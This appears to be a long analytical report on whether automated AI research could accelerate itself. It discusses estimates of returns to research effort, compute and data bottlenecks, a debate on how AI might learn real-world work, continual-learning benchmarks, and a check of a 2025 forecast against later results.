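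Anthropic has tested research judgement on a smaller scale. It found 129 moments in real work sessions at which a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, and asked its models to suggest the next step. The judge, a copy of Claude that could see how each session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

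How much this weakness slows progress depends on how much of AI research a program can score. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs come years apart, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents already do this well. AI as Normal Technology predicts rapid gains on checkable problems, such as making models more efficient, but doubts that these will lead to broad or explosive progress. METR's assessment partly supports Anthropic, since the pace doubled while people still chose the direction of the research. But METR measured that doubling mainly on checkable tasks, so we don't know whether progress has sped up as much on work that no program can score.

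## Would AI-run research speed itself up or meet diminishing returns?

Anthropic's pace doubled, by METR's measure, while people still directed the research. If AI systems took over that research, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement would probably be harder to find than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

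### The parameter r

Economists compare the two forces with a single number, r. Software capability here means how much a developer can do with a fixed amount of computing hardware, so it doubles when the same result takes half the computation. Then

r = doublings of software capability per doubling of cumulative research effort

Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, measured for instance in researcher-years. If r is 1.5, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years makes the software 2^1.5 (about 2.8) times as good.

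When AI does the research, the amount of research labour depends on the software. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes this as L = C × A, where L is AI labour, C the computing power given to research and A the software's efficiency. If C stays fixed, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. We can then work out how long each doubling of capability takes compared with the one before.

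1. To double capability, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last.
2. Twice as many AI researchers are available to supply that effort.
3. Time is effort divided by labour, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

With r = 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much effort as the one before but has twice the labour, so it takes 0.79 times as long. With r = 0.75, each doubling needs 2.52 times as much effort, so it takes 1.26 times as long even with twice the labour.

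| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Total time for all doublings (first = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.26 | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.6 |

Taken literally, the last column means infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Physical limits would stop any real system long before that, so the important question is how far the process gets. With r = 1.5, the pace is ten times the original after ten doublings, when the software is about 1,000 times as good. With r = 1.2, reaching that pace takes 20 doublings, or a millionfold improvement, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

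Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation if r stayed at published estimates and nothing else slowed progress. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

### Where the estimates come from

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used two methods, one of which measured effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty range included values below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence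 Explosion?*, had already argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

Ho and Whitfill's second method used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computation. If software progress has been steady, then

r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

where g_A, g_K and g_L are the yearly growth rates of software efficiency, computation and staff, and ε is the share of research spending that goes on computation. They put ε at about two-thirds. They took software efficiency to be growing about threefold a year, computation 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold, which are continuous growth rates of 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

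The answer depends heavily on the first of those numbers. Using Epoch AI's more recent estimate of tenfold a year raises r to 2.0, and the ends of that estimate's wide range give 0.6 and 3.4. Uncertainty about the past rate of software progress alone therefore allows for both a process that dies out and one that accelerates very fast.

The measures of effort also have gaps. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision work that inspired the residual connections used in language models. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

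The model behind the estimates has problems too. Economists designed it for whole economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many excellent researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

It also counts AI researchers without accounting for how intelligent they are. Ord says it describes a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower r. A researcher who is twice as smart may be worth far more than two ordinary ones, but intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency.

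### Is hardware the limit?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think, and in a software intelligence explosion the supply of chips hardly grows. Suppose research effort is (computation)^ε × (labour)^(1 − ε), with ε at two-thirds as before. Doubling labour alone then multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of only 26 per cent. In this model, progress accelerates only if (1 − ε) × r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill note that this divides every estimate by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6.

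A stricter version of the objection holds that labour can't replace computation beyond a certain point. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets this out with a standard economic formula:

pace of progress = [½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is computation, L is labour, and both start at 1. The more negative ρ is, the less easily labour can replace computation. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the pace can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ). An estimate of ρ = −0.4 for American manufacturing gives a maximum of about six times today's pace. Davidson reports that estimates across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which give maximums of roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. Near the maximum, more researchers add almost nothing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so with r = 1.5, each doubling would take about 1.59 times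 as long as the last.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute computation for researchers. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using far more computation per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. In 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computation went with a 2.6 per cent rise in computation per researcher. On that evidence, limited hardware would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

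The result reversed when they assumed that larger models require larger experiments. Their estimate of substitutability fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. But they had no direct figures for most companies' research computation, so they set it at a third of training computation for every company and year. This assumption holds constant the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

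Davidson has several replies to the objection. Estimates from manufacturing come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI labour might grow by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. More efficient software allows more experiments on the same chips. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can now run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models than they could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

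The last reply is the strongest because it rests on what happened in AI, though total computation grew quickly throughout those years. Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent even with limited hardware. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computation within a year, without new hardware.

In Forethought's September 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Davidson conceded that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training computation stopped growing, because some improvements help more when developers train models with more computation and data. That would halve r. An r of 1.5 would become 0.75, and each doubling would take 26 per cent longer than the last instead of 21 per cent less time. The whole range from 1.2 to 1.9 would also fall below 1. Davidson writes that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence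 explosion", though he classes it as a shortage of computation, not data.

A realistic guess is that algorithmic progress would be half as fast if computation were held fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. On a logarithmic scale, progress for small models was 44 per cent as fast as progress at the largest scale. However, a frontier company would hold computation fixed at a very large scale, where many of these improvements already pay off, so its progress might slow by less.

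### Two handicaps from data

Davidson argues that data would slow a software explosion but not stop it from accelerating. He doesn't expect too little data, because better software can reach the same capability with less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. He does expect two other handicaps.

The first is the difficulty AI would have with unfamiliar techniques, which he calls a "paradigm tax". When a company could make about as much progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers, he expects that AI would probably be much faster and more numerous than people but still need far more data to learn a new skill. Today's models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They have learned the transformer well because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and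 programs that use it.

A technique that AI had just invented would have no large body of examples for models to learn from. A write-up of the discovery wouldn't be enough, just as one paper wasn't enough to teach today's models about the transformer. The AI would have to produce many varied examples of the technique in use, or the company would have to avoid techniques that its models couldn't master. Either choice would slow progress. This problem would disappear once models could learn a new idea from as little material as a person needs.

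Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, expects more trouble here than Davidson does. He told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be bad at producing new paradigms. He also expects many small delays in collecting new kinds of data and learning to use them, which together could add several years.

The second handicap concerns data quality. Developers have raised quality by filtering out poor material and paying experts to demonstrate good work. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. These methods bring the data closer to the best that people can do. To go beyond that "human-quality ceiling", AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen, for example by thinking longer about each problem, as in the amplification method described earlier.

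Developers can already do this to some extent. People can write a task they can't solve and still check the answer, so a model that solves it produces better data than any person could. But constructing such data uses computation, which would be scarce in a software explosion. Davidson expects the two handicaps together to make the explosion take at most about twice as long.

### Does the handicap grow?

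Forethought argues that progress can still accelerate when every step takes 50 per cent longer. The arithmetic is correct as long as the slowdown is the same at every step. The table assumes r = 1.5 and a first doubling that takes 50 per cent longer, and shows what happens if the slowdown factor then grows with each doubling. Times are multiples of the first doubling's length without the slowdown.

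| Handicap | 1st doubling | 5th | 10th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 4.8 |
| Every step 50% longer | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 7.3 |
| Starts at 50%, factor grows 10% per step | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 11.8 |
| Starts at 50%, factor grows 26% per step | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | no limit |
| Starts at 50%, factor grows 40% per step | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | no limit |

Acceleration ends once the handicap factor grows by more than 26 per cent per doubling, because 0.79 × 1.26 is about 1. The threshold is 12 per cent when r is 1.2 and 39 per cent when r is 1.9. Growth of 26 per cent per doubling multiplies the factor by ten over ten doublings.

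Davidson expects a constant handicap because no step above the ceiling can draw on a stock of better human data. Losing that stock makes every step harder, but it shouldn't make later steps harder than earlier ones. He also describes a model in which the loss raises r. In that model, quality gets gradually harder to improve as data approaches the ceiling, so the historical record already includes a growing difficulty, which would end once AI passed the ceiling.

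The argument shows that developers lose the human stock only once, but constructing better data could still take more effort at each level. We can't use the historical estimates of r to rule this out, because they come from years when developers were mostly collecting and filtering what people had produced. A growing handicap is equivalent to a lower r. In the table, growth of 10 per cent per step has the same effect as reducing r from 1.5 to 1.24, and growth of 26 per cent has the same effect as reducing it to 1.

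How much this matters depends on how much past progress came from data. In the small pretraining experiment described earlier, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. If that share applies to frontier models, and each doubling of effort above the ceiling brings half as many doublings from data as before, overall progress per doubling of effort falls by a third and r falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The share is very uncertain, but this is why Ho and Whitfill say an explosion could be less likely if most software progress turns out to be data progress.

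A constant handicap is most plausible where checking doesn't get harder as the work improves, as in mathematics with proof checkers. Much of AI research also gives quick feedback because, as Chan and colleagues note, agents can change a training method, run it and see whether it helps. Davidson adds that data is already close to the human ceiling in many areas, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect must be small. METR's finding that progress has sped up fits this, though AI companies were also using more computation and buying more data.

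Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that models will become reliable at many tasks they could rarely do before, but not intelligent enough to transform a field. The proofs of 2026 count against that forecast in mathematics, but it could still hold for work that is harder to check.

The handicap is more likely to grow where AI has to judge its own work. In the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, models soon stopped benefiting from judging their own answers, and agreement between attempts was a poor guide to correctness on hard problems. The models had no outside checks, so the experiments were a harsher test than a company's research programme would be. But some research decisions, such as which of several year-long projects to pursue, also have almost no outside checks.

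A reader commenting on Forethought's article raises a related objection. Good research judgement comes from experience, which soon goes out of date in a fast-moving field. A model that learns slowly from experience might never catch up with the field it is changing. If so, AI might need to learn roughly as efficiently as people do before an explosion could begin, whereas Davidson expects AI to reach that efficiency during the explosion.

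Some obstacles, such as large training runs that can take three months or more, add a fixed time to each step instead of lengthening it in proportion. Suppose every doubling includes a fixed wait equal to a fifth of the first doubling's length, and the rest shrinks as it would with r = 1.5. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, but never less than a fifth as long as the first, so the pace of progress levels off at five times its starting rate. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but they found no direct evidence on how far this would work.

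Data therefore seems a weaker reason than hardware to expect acceleration to fail. The data handicap would have to keep growing to stop acceleration, while a single halving of r because of fixed computation would be enough. Data could still matter more at an earlier stage. Davidson thinks it might significantly delay the automation of AI research, especially if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly and developers have to build training tasks for most parts of the work.

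### A sceptical economic reply

The parameter r describes what happens after AI has taken over research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do part of the work. In their model, progress accelerates without extra people or hardware if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

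Each term is the percentage change in one quantity for a 1 per cent change in another. The first is r, and the other two measure how much of each improvement feeds back into research. If any of the three is small, the loop is weak, even if the others are large.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI-run research to speed itself up, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Gains reported by engineers since coding agents appeared put the figure at about 9 per cent, which may be too high. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, but a fourfold gain is needed. The feedback loop is therefore about 60 per cent as strong as it needs to be, though it has been getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion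 very seriously, accept that AI has not yet reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

Passing the threshold might produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If AI is good at improving only one of two processes that each take up half of a model's training time, Amdahl's law limits the gain to a factor of two. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of network.

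Tasks that only people can do could have the same effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that research capacity eventually grows at the lower of two rates: the growth rate of effective computation, and the rate at which the limit set by human-only tasks rises as their share shrinks.

Under Amdahl's law, halving the share of research work that people still do doubles the maximum speed of research. With r = 1.5, each doubling of capability needs 1.59 times as much effort as the last, so the human share would have to fall by more than 37 per cent per doubling for progress to accelerate. If it fell by only 20 per cent, each doubling would take 27 per cent longer than the last, even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

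Cunningham and colleagues' economic argument also includes a second loop, which favours acceleration. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. This loop already operates in AI companies, and it would loosen the hardware limits that make a software-only explosion doubtful. It is slower, because it requires making chips and building data centres.

AI companies hold much of the evidence that could narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets these companies spend on running AI researchers, and they want companies to report what share of technical advances AI produces. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computation and comparing how much they improve the software. They also suggest testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, though only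 organisations that can afford a frontier training run could test this fully.

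## Can AI learn the rest of the world's work without real-world practice?

If AI systems took over AI research, they would get constant practice at it, because their developer's own experiments would supply both the problems and the results, but they would get no such practice at nursing, litigation or running a factory. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues that AI will master most other work only after companies have deployed it throughout the economy, but Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the wait could be short.

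Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to score ever higher on its developers' tests without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to measure.

### Reed's case for practice

Reed starts by observing that models are good at what they have practised. He notes that they can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are nowhere near able to practise law. He also sees little sign that reinforcement learning on some skills carries over to others, though the office-task experiment described earlier found more transfer than he allows for.

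Reed argues that for most work, AI companies have nothing for models to practise on. A program is text, so a public collection of programs contains the work itself, but text about other jobs is mostly description, commentary and advice. Claude can write convincing advice about the tabletop game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it, because it learned to produce text that looks like good advice. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He guesses that without the internet, today's coding ability would have required tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other work is in that position now.

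Better sample efficiency wouldn't solve this problem, because even a learner that needs a thousandth as much data can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Reed doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's war effort most.

He also doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, partly because a laboratory that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation is accurate. He points out that even in programming, maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test.

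His other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no central planner has. Customers in a simulated restaurant want whatever the designer thinks customers want, whereas real customers reveal their preferences by choosing. Data on those preferences may not exist until they choose, in which case even a perfect simulator couldn't produce it.

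Reed concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their models widely and persuade customers to share the results. They could instead recreate parts of the economy, for instance by building factories and recording the workers, but this would also take time and a lot of money. He makes an exception for coding and for some legal and marketing work, which AI companies do themselves. He admits that parts of the argument are guesses.

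### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's September article, Davidson distinguishes a trained network, which is the set of weights that training produces, from the learning algorithm. The learning algorithm is the procedure that produces those weights, including the network's design and the rule for adjusting them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Similarly, a physicist can't practise medicine, but the same human brain can learn either subject.

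On this view, it doesn't matter much if the model that automates AI research is bad at nursing, as long as it can invent a procedure that learns nursing from about as much experience as a human trainee needs. Davidson suggests looking for such a procedure in three steps.

1. Develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics.
2. Test how quickly it learns very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and awkward government computer systems, along with a few real-world tasks.
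3. Revise the method and repeat until it learns all of them quickly.

He isn't sure that better training from scratch would be enough. He has more hope for in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its input without changing its weights. This already needs far less data than training. He expects it to improve greatly if models can store their own internal representations instead of only words. Models could also expand a small amount of real data into a larger synthetic set.

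Davidson estimates that companies could gather the data quickly once a better learner exists. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 330 years of experience, or roughly eight full careers. For skills specific to one role, the AI would have to follow the person in that role, as an apprentice would.

Reed and Davidson therefore agree that AI will need real-world data, but they disagree about how much and how long it will take to collect.

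### Does a good digital learner work elsewhere?

Davidson's examples show that one learning algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it stays efficient in all of them. The transformer can learn to control a robot, but it needs a great deal of robot data. AlphaZero had the exact rules of every game and an unambiguous result at the end, neither of which a nurse or a negotiator has.

Human learning is the best example of transfer, because people learn new trades quickly. But the human brain evolved in a physical and social world and later proved able to do mathematics. Davidson's plan requires transfer in the opposite direction, from digital tasks to physical and social ones. He answers that AI companies can measure this transfer and correct for failures, which evolution did not do. This is an advantage only if the few real-world tasks in the test are varied enough to reveal the failures.

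In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that robots lack a good enough learning algorithm. With very little training, people can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough. An algorithm that learned as quickly as a person could largely solve robotics. Without one, developers have to send robots into a thousand homes to learn to fold laundry.

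At the time, Patel was pessimistic about the pace of progress. He found it very implausible that automated researchers would soon discover how to learn like people while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child. One of his examples was a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A developer could easily train a model to do this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's day contains many other small judgements. People are valuable partly because they can make such judgements without anyone having to build a training process for each one.

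Patel has since changed his mind about the timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. His new forecast depends mainly on how fast he expects automated research to go, so it isn't evidence that models have begun to learn as people do.

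### What recordings of work can teach

Companies already record manual workers to train robots. If the 1,000 people in Davidson's estimate each recorded 40 hours a week, they would produce about 690,000 hours in four months. That amount is feasible, since *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites a robot model, Dyna-2, that trained on a million hours of human video.

It could also be cheap for some jobs. According to The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, a worker in Jakarta can earn up to $187 a month on top of ordinary wages by recording five or six hours a day. At that rate, roughly $1.50 an hour, recordings of one job would cost about $1 million, though surgeons and lawyers would presumably want far more.

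However, much of the footage is useless. Albert Causo, who runs a robotics company in Singapore, argues that an hour may contain five usable minutes or fewer, according to The Business Times. Video doesn't show, for example, how hard a person grips an object. In *EgoStudy* (2026), Yuan, Guo and colleagues kept about 1,850 of some 18,000 hours of raw video. If a tenth of Davidson's 330 years were usable, 33 years would remain, which is still most of a career.

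*EgoStudy* also tested how much such video helps. The researchers trained two kinds of robot model, keeping the amount of robot data fixed while raising the share of their human video used in training from 1 to 100 per cent. On tasks in a simulated kitchen, one model's success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent and the other's from 39.6 to 45.4. These gains amount to only 13 and 14 more successes per 240 trials, so chance may account for part of them.

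The extra video made the models better at predicting how far a robot's wrist should move, but not consistently better at predicting finger movements. The researchers suspect that human and robot hands differ too much and that cameras track fingers poorly. Long, unsplit recordings worked less well than clips that each showed one complete action. This matters for Davidson's plan, which relies on people simply recording their day. Transformer likewise reports that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

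Other results are more encouraging. *HumanScale* (2026) found that training on human video prepared robots for unfamiliar situations better than training on robot data did. *EgoScale* (2026) used more than 20,000 hours of video and found no sign of a limit to improvement, although each equal gain required multiplying the data by the same factor. Variety seems to matter as much as quantity. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a study in which robots learned from human video only after training on enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. In one case, performance in settings shown only in the human video then rose from 32 to 71 per cent. An AI would therefore probably learn more from a thousand people in different workplaces than from a thousand on the same production line.

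All these experiments used today's learning algorithms, while Davidson's estimate assumes a much better one. A better algorithm might not need anyone to cut the video into clips. But it couldn't recover a grip strength that the camera never recorded, so the robot would have to learn that by handling objects. People, too, learn a trade by both watching and trying it.

Transformer quotes a similar objection from Reed. He would expect the first attempt to fail even after months in which every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions. Someone who understands the job would also have to check what the AI had learned from the recordings, and Peter McIntyre complains that there are too few experts to build RL environments.

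### Can a laboratory recognise a better learner?

Reed doubts that isolated researchers could even choose between two learning algorithms without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Patel answers a similar objection by proposing tests that don't depend on how the AI works, such as measuring how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. Such a test captures learning instead of stored skill, but a laboratory that used it for long enough might end up with an algorithm good only at learning games.

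At least one researcher expects AI to beat games many years before it fully automates work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil predicts that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

Researchers use the term "continual learning" for improvement through experience, and in 2026 several groups developed ways to measure it. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood designed *Continual-ARC* (November 2026) to separate remembering old tasks from getting better at new ones. In each puzzle, the system has to work out a rule that turns one grid into another. It can request up to eight examples and has up to eight attempts. The penalty is one point for each example or wrong answer, and 16 points for failing the puzzle.

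After 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, the researchers stopped each system's learning and gave it two tests. One used new puzzles with the same rules, and the other used 100 new rules. They then compared the system's costs with those of the same system without that experience. The table shows the savings from experience for two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

| What the system kept from experience | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
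|---|---|---|
| GLM's own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM's notes, written with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |
| A library of programs written by Qwen | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to Qwen's weights | 57% | 29% |

Only the last figure in the right-hand column is clearly different from zero. Notes and programs helped a system repeat old work, but training the weights made it better at work it hadn't seen. Training on several users' tasks at once gave the model more variety and further improved its results on new rules.

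This is evidence for Davidson's claim that practice can produce a better learner, and that a laboratory can detect one. But Qwen learned by imitating the moves of GLM, which had instructions from experts. The company with the best model has no such teacher, and when Lenton and colleagues tried reinforcement learning and training Qwen on its own outputs, neither worked.

Tests closer to real work also show that current systems learn little from experience. In *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues gave models sequences of related tasks, such as answering 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, which changed halfway through. They measured how much of the possible improvement each system achieved. For example, a system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have achieved a quarter.

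Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, 25.4 per cent, with its full history in view. It scored 18.2 per cent when it kept notes instead. Systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. Newer models may do better, since this test used models from the first half of the year.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) covers 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and a system must pass one to reach the next. Lessons from earlier levels should help with later ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of all levels and completed 23.3 per cent of the tasks. A system with a fixed 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46 per cent of the levels and complete about 24 per cent of the tasks. The scores therefore give no clear sign that Claude Code improved from level to level, though later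 levels may have been harder. Feedback and a second attempt raised scores by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but some of that gain may come from having another try.

Notes could still help with the habits and rules of a particular workplace. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that lessons stored by one model also helped other models, so a firm could keep its experience when it switched models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI may not need to learn as people do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei places in-context learning somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning.

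### Would firms share their data?

Some firms already record workers to train robots. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a woman who packs aprons at an Indian textile factory says she has had to wear a camera three times. She learned from the reporter that the recordings were for training robots. Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers’ heads* summarises a Guardian investigation of six Indian factories, in which several companies said they had paid the factories and obtained permission from managers. The workers received no separate payment. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a start-up that pays gig workers to film physical tasks and counts three frontier AI laboratories among its customers.

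These cases provide little evidence about firms whose value lies in what they know. A drug company's failed experiments or a bank's lending records might be trade secrets, unlike the way workers pack aprons. A firm that shares such data may be training an AI that its competitors can also buy. Davidson acknowledges that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

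Davidson thinks high enough prices could change this. If an AI trained on a firm's data can create value across the whole economy, its developer can afford to pay more than the firm would ever have earned, perhaps in shares. The developer could also train a private version for that firm. Once one firm in a competitive industry had accepted such a deal, its rivals would find it hard to refuse one. He guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

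Private versions would learn more slowly, however, because each would see only one firm's experience. With ten firms of equal size, each version would learn from a tenth of the industry's data. Davidson also accepts that employees might resist training their replacements and the law might delay some uses of customer data. His argument applies less well to hospitals, schools and government offices, because they face less competition. If firms refused to share, Reed thinks AI companies might enter industries one at a time and collect the data themselves.

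### How fast can practice go?

Both sides cite self-driving cars. Davidson notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo needed vastly more data to train its cars. The gap shows how much room there is for a better learning algorithm, although the teenager has already spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that self-driving cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours. Safety and practical problems limited how quickly developers could try something, learn from it and try again.

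A better learner would remove only part of that delay, because developers must also show that a car is safe. Suppose human drivers have a serious crash once every million miles. A new system would have to drive about three million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars each driving 300 miles a day would take 100 days to cover that distance, and developers might have to start again each time they found a serious fault.

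Many copies working at once can speed up learning as well as testing. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel describes AI agents that do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a shared model. A reader commented on the essay that such a group could learn faster than a person even if it needed 1,000 times as much data. For example, if a person needs 2,000 hours to learn a job, the AI would need two million, which 10,000 copies could complete in 200 hours each, or five 40-hour weeks. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would meet most of the common problems and the millionth would rarely see anything new.

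This weakens Reed's argument about markets. Nobody knows in advance what customers will want, and human entrepreneurs find out by opening a business and making changes. An AI that learned as efficiently would need no more attempts, and it could run many at once. Reed is right that it couldn't learn this entirely inside a data centre, because real customers would still have to respond, but the real-world deployment might be small and short.

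Practice takes longest where trials are few or results are slow. As the same comment points out, an AI can't send 1,000 copies of itself to fight 1,000 different wars. According to Transformer, even people who expect rapid progress accept that finding out which medicines slow ageing might take 60 years.

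## How have forecasts of slow and fast progress fared?

Several people in these disputes made dated predictions, some of which can now be checked. The forecasts of slow progress did badly on mathematics and better on everyday work. The best-known forecast of fast progress predicted more than had happened by 2025, but its authors were then surprised by how much AI was speeding up research in 2026.

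### A slow forecast from March 2025

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a capable person can). In Ruthenis's view, models can solve problems whose solutions appear in their training data, but generalise only a little beyond them. A long task takes a model further and further from anything it has memorised, so Ruthenis expected agents to keep failing at complex work.

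| Prediction in March 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2025 | Failed, but because progress was slower: 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Longer reasoning would not lead to maths "being solved" | Largely failed |
| Reports of AI innovating on its own would prove "misleading or cherry-picked" | Failed in mathematics |
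| By the end of 2025, the evidence would have all but ruled out other views | Failed |
| Reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" | Weakened, but not settled |
| Benchmark gains would overstate usefulness in real work | Held so far |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring only subtle improvements | Hard to judge |
| Any mass layoffs in favour of AI would be a mistake | Not come due |
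| In the 2030s, language models would be useful tools but not AGI | Not come due |
| Somebody would find a different approach that leads to AGI, probably in the 2030s | Not come due |

The prediction about GPT models is hard to judge because it assumed that each model would use far more training computation than the last, with GPT-6 using about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, and the names no longer indicate the scale.

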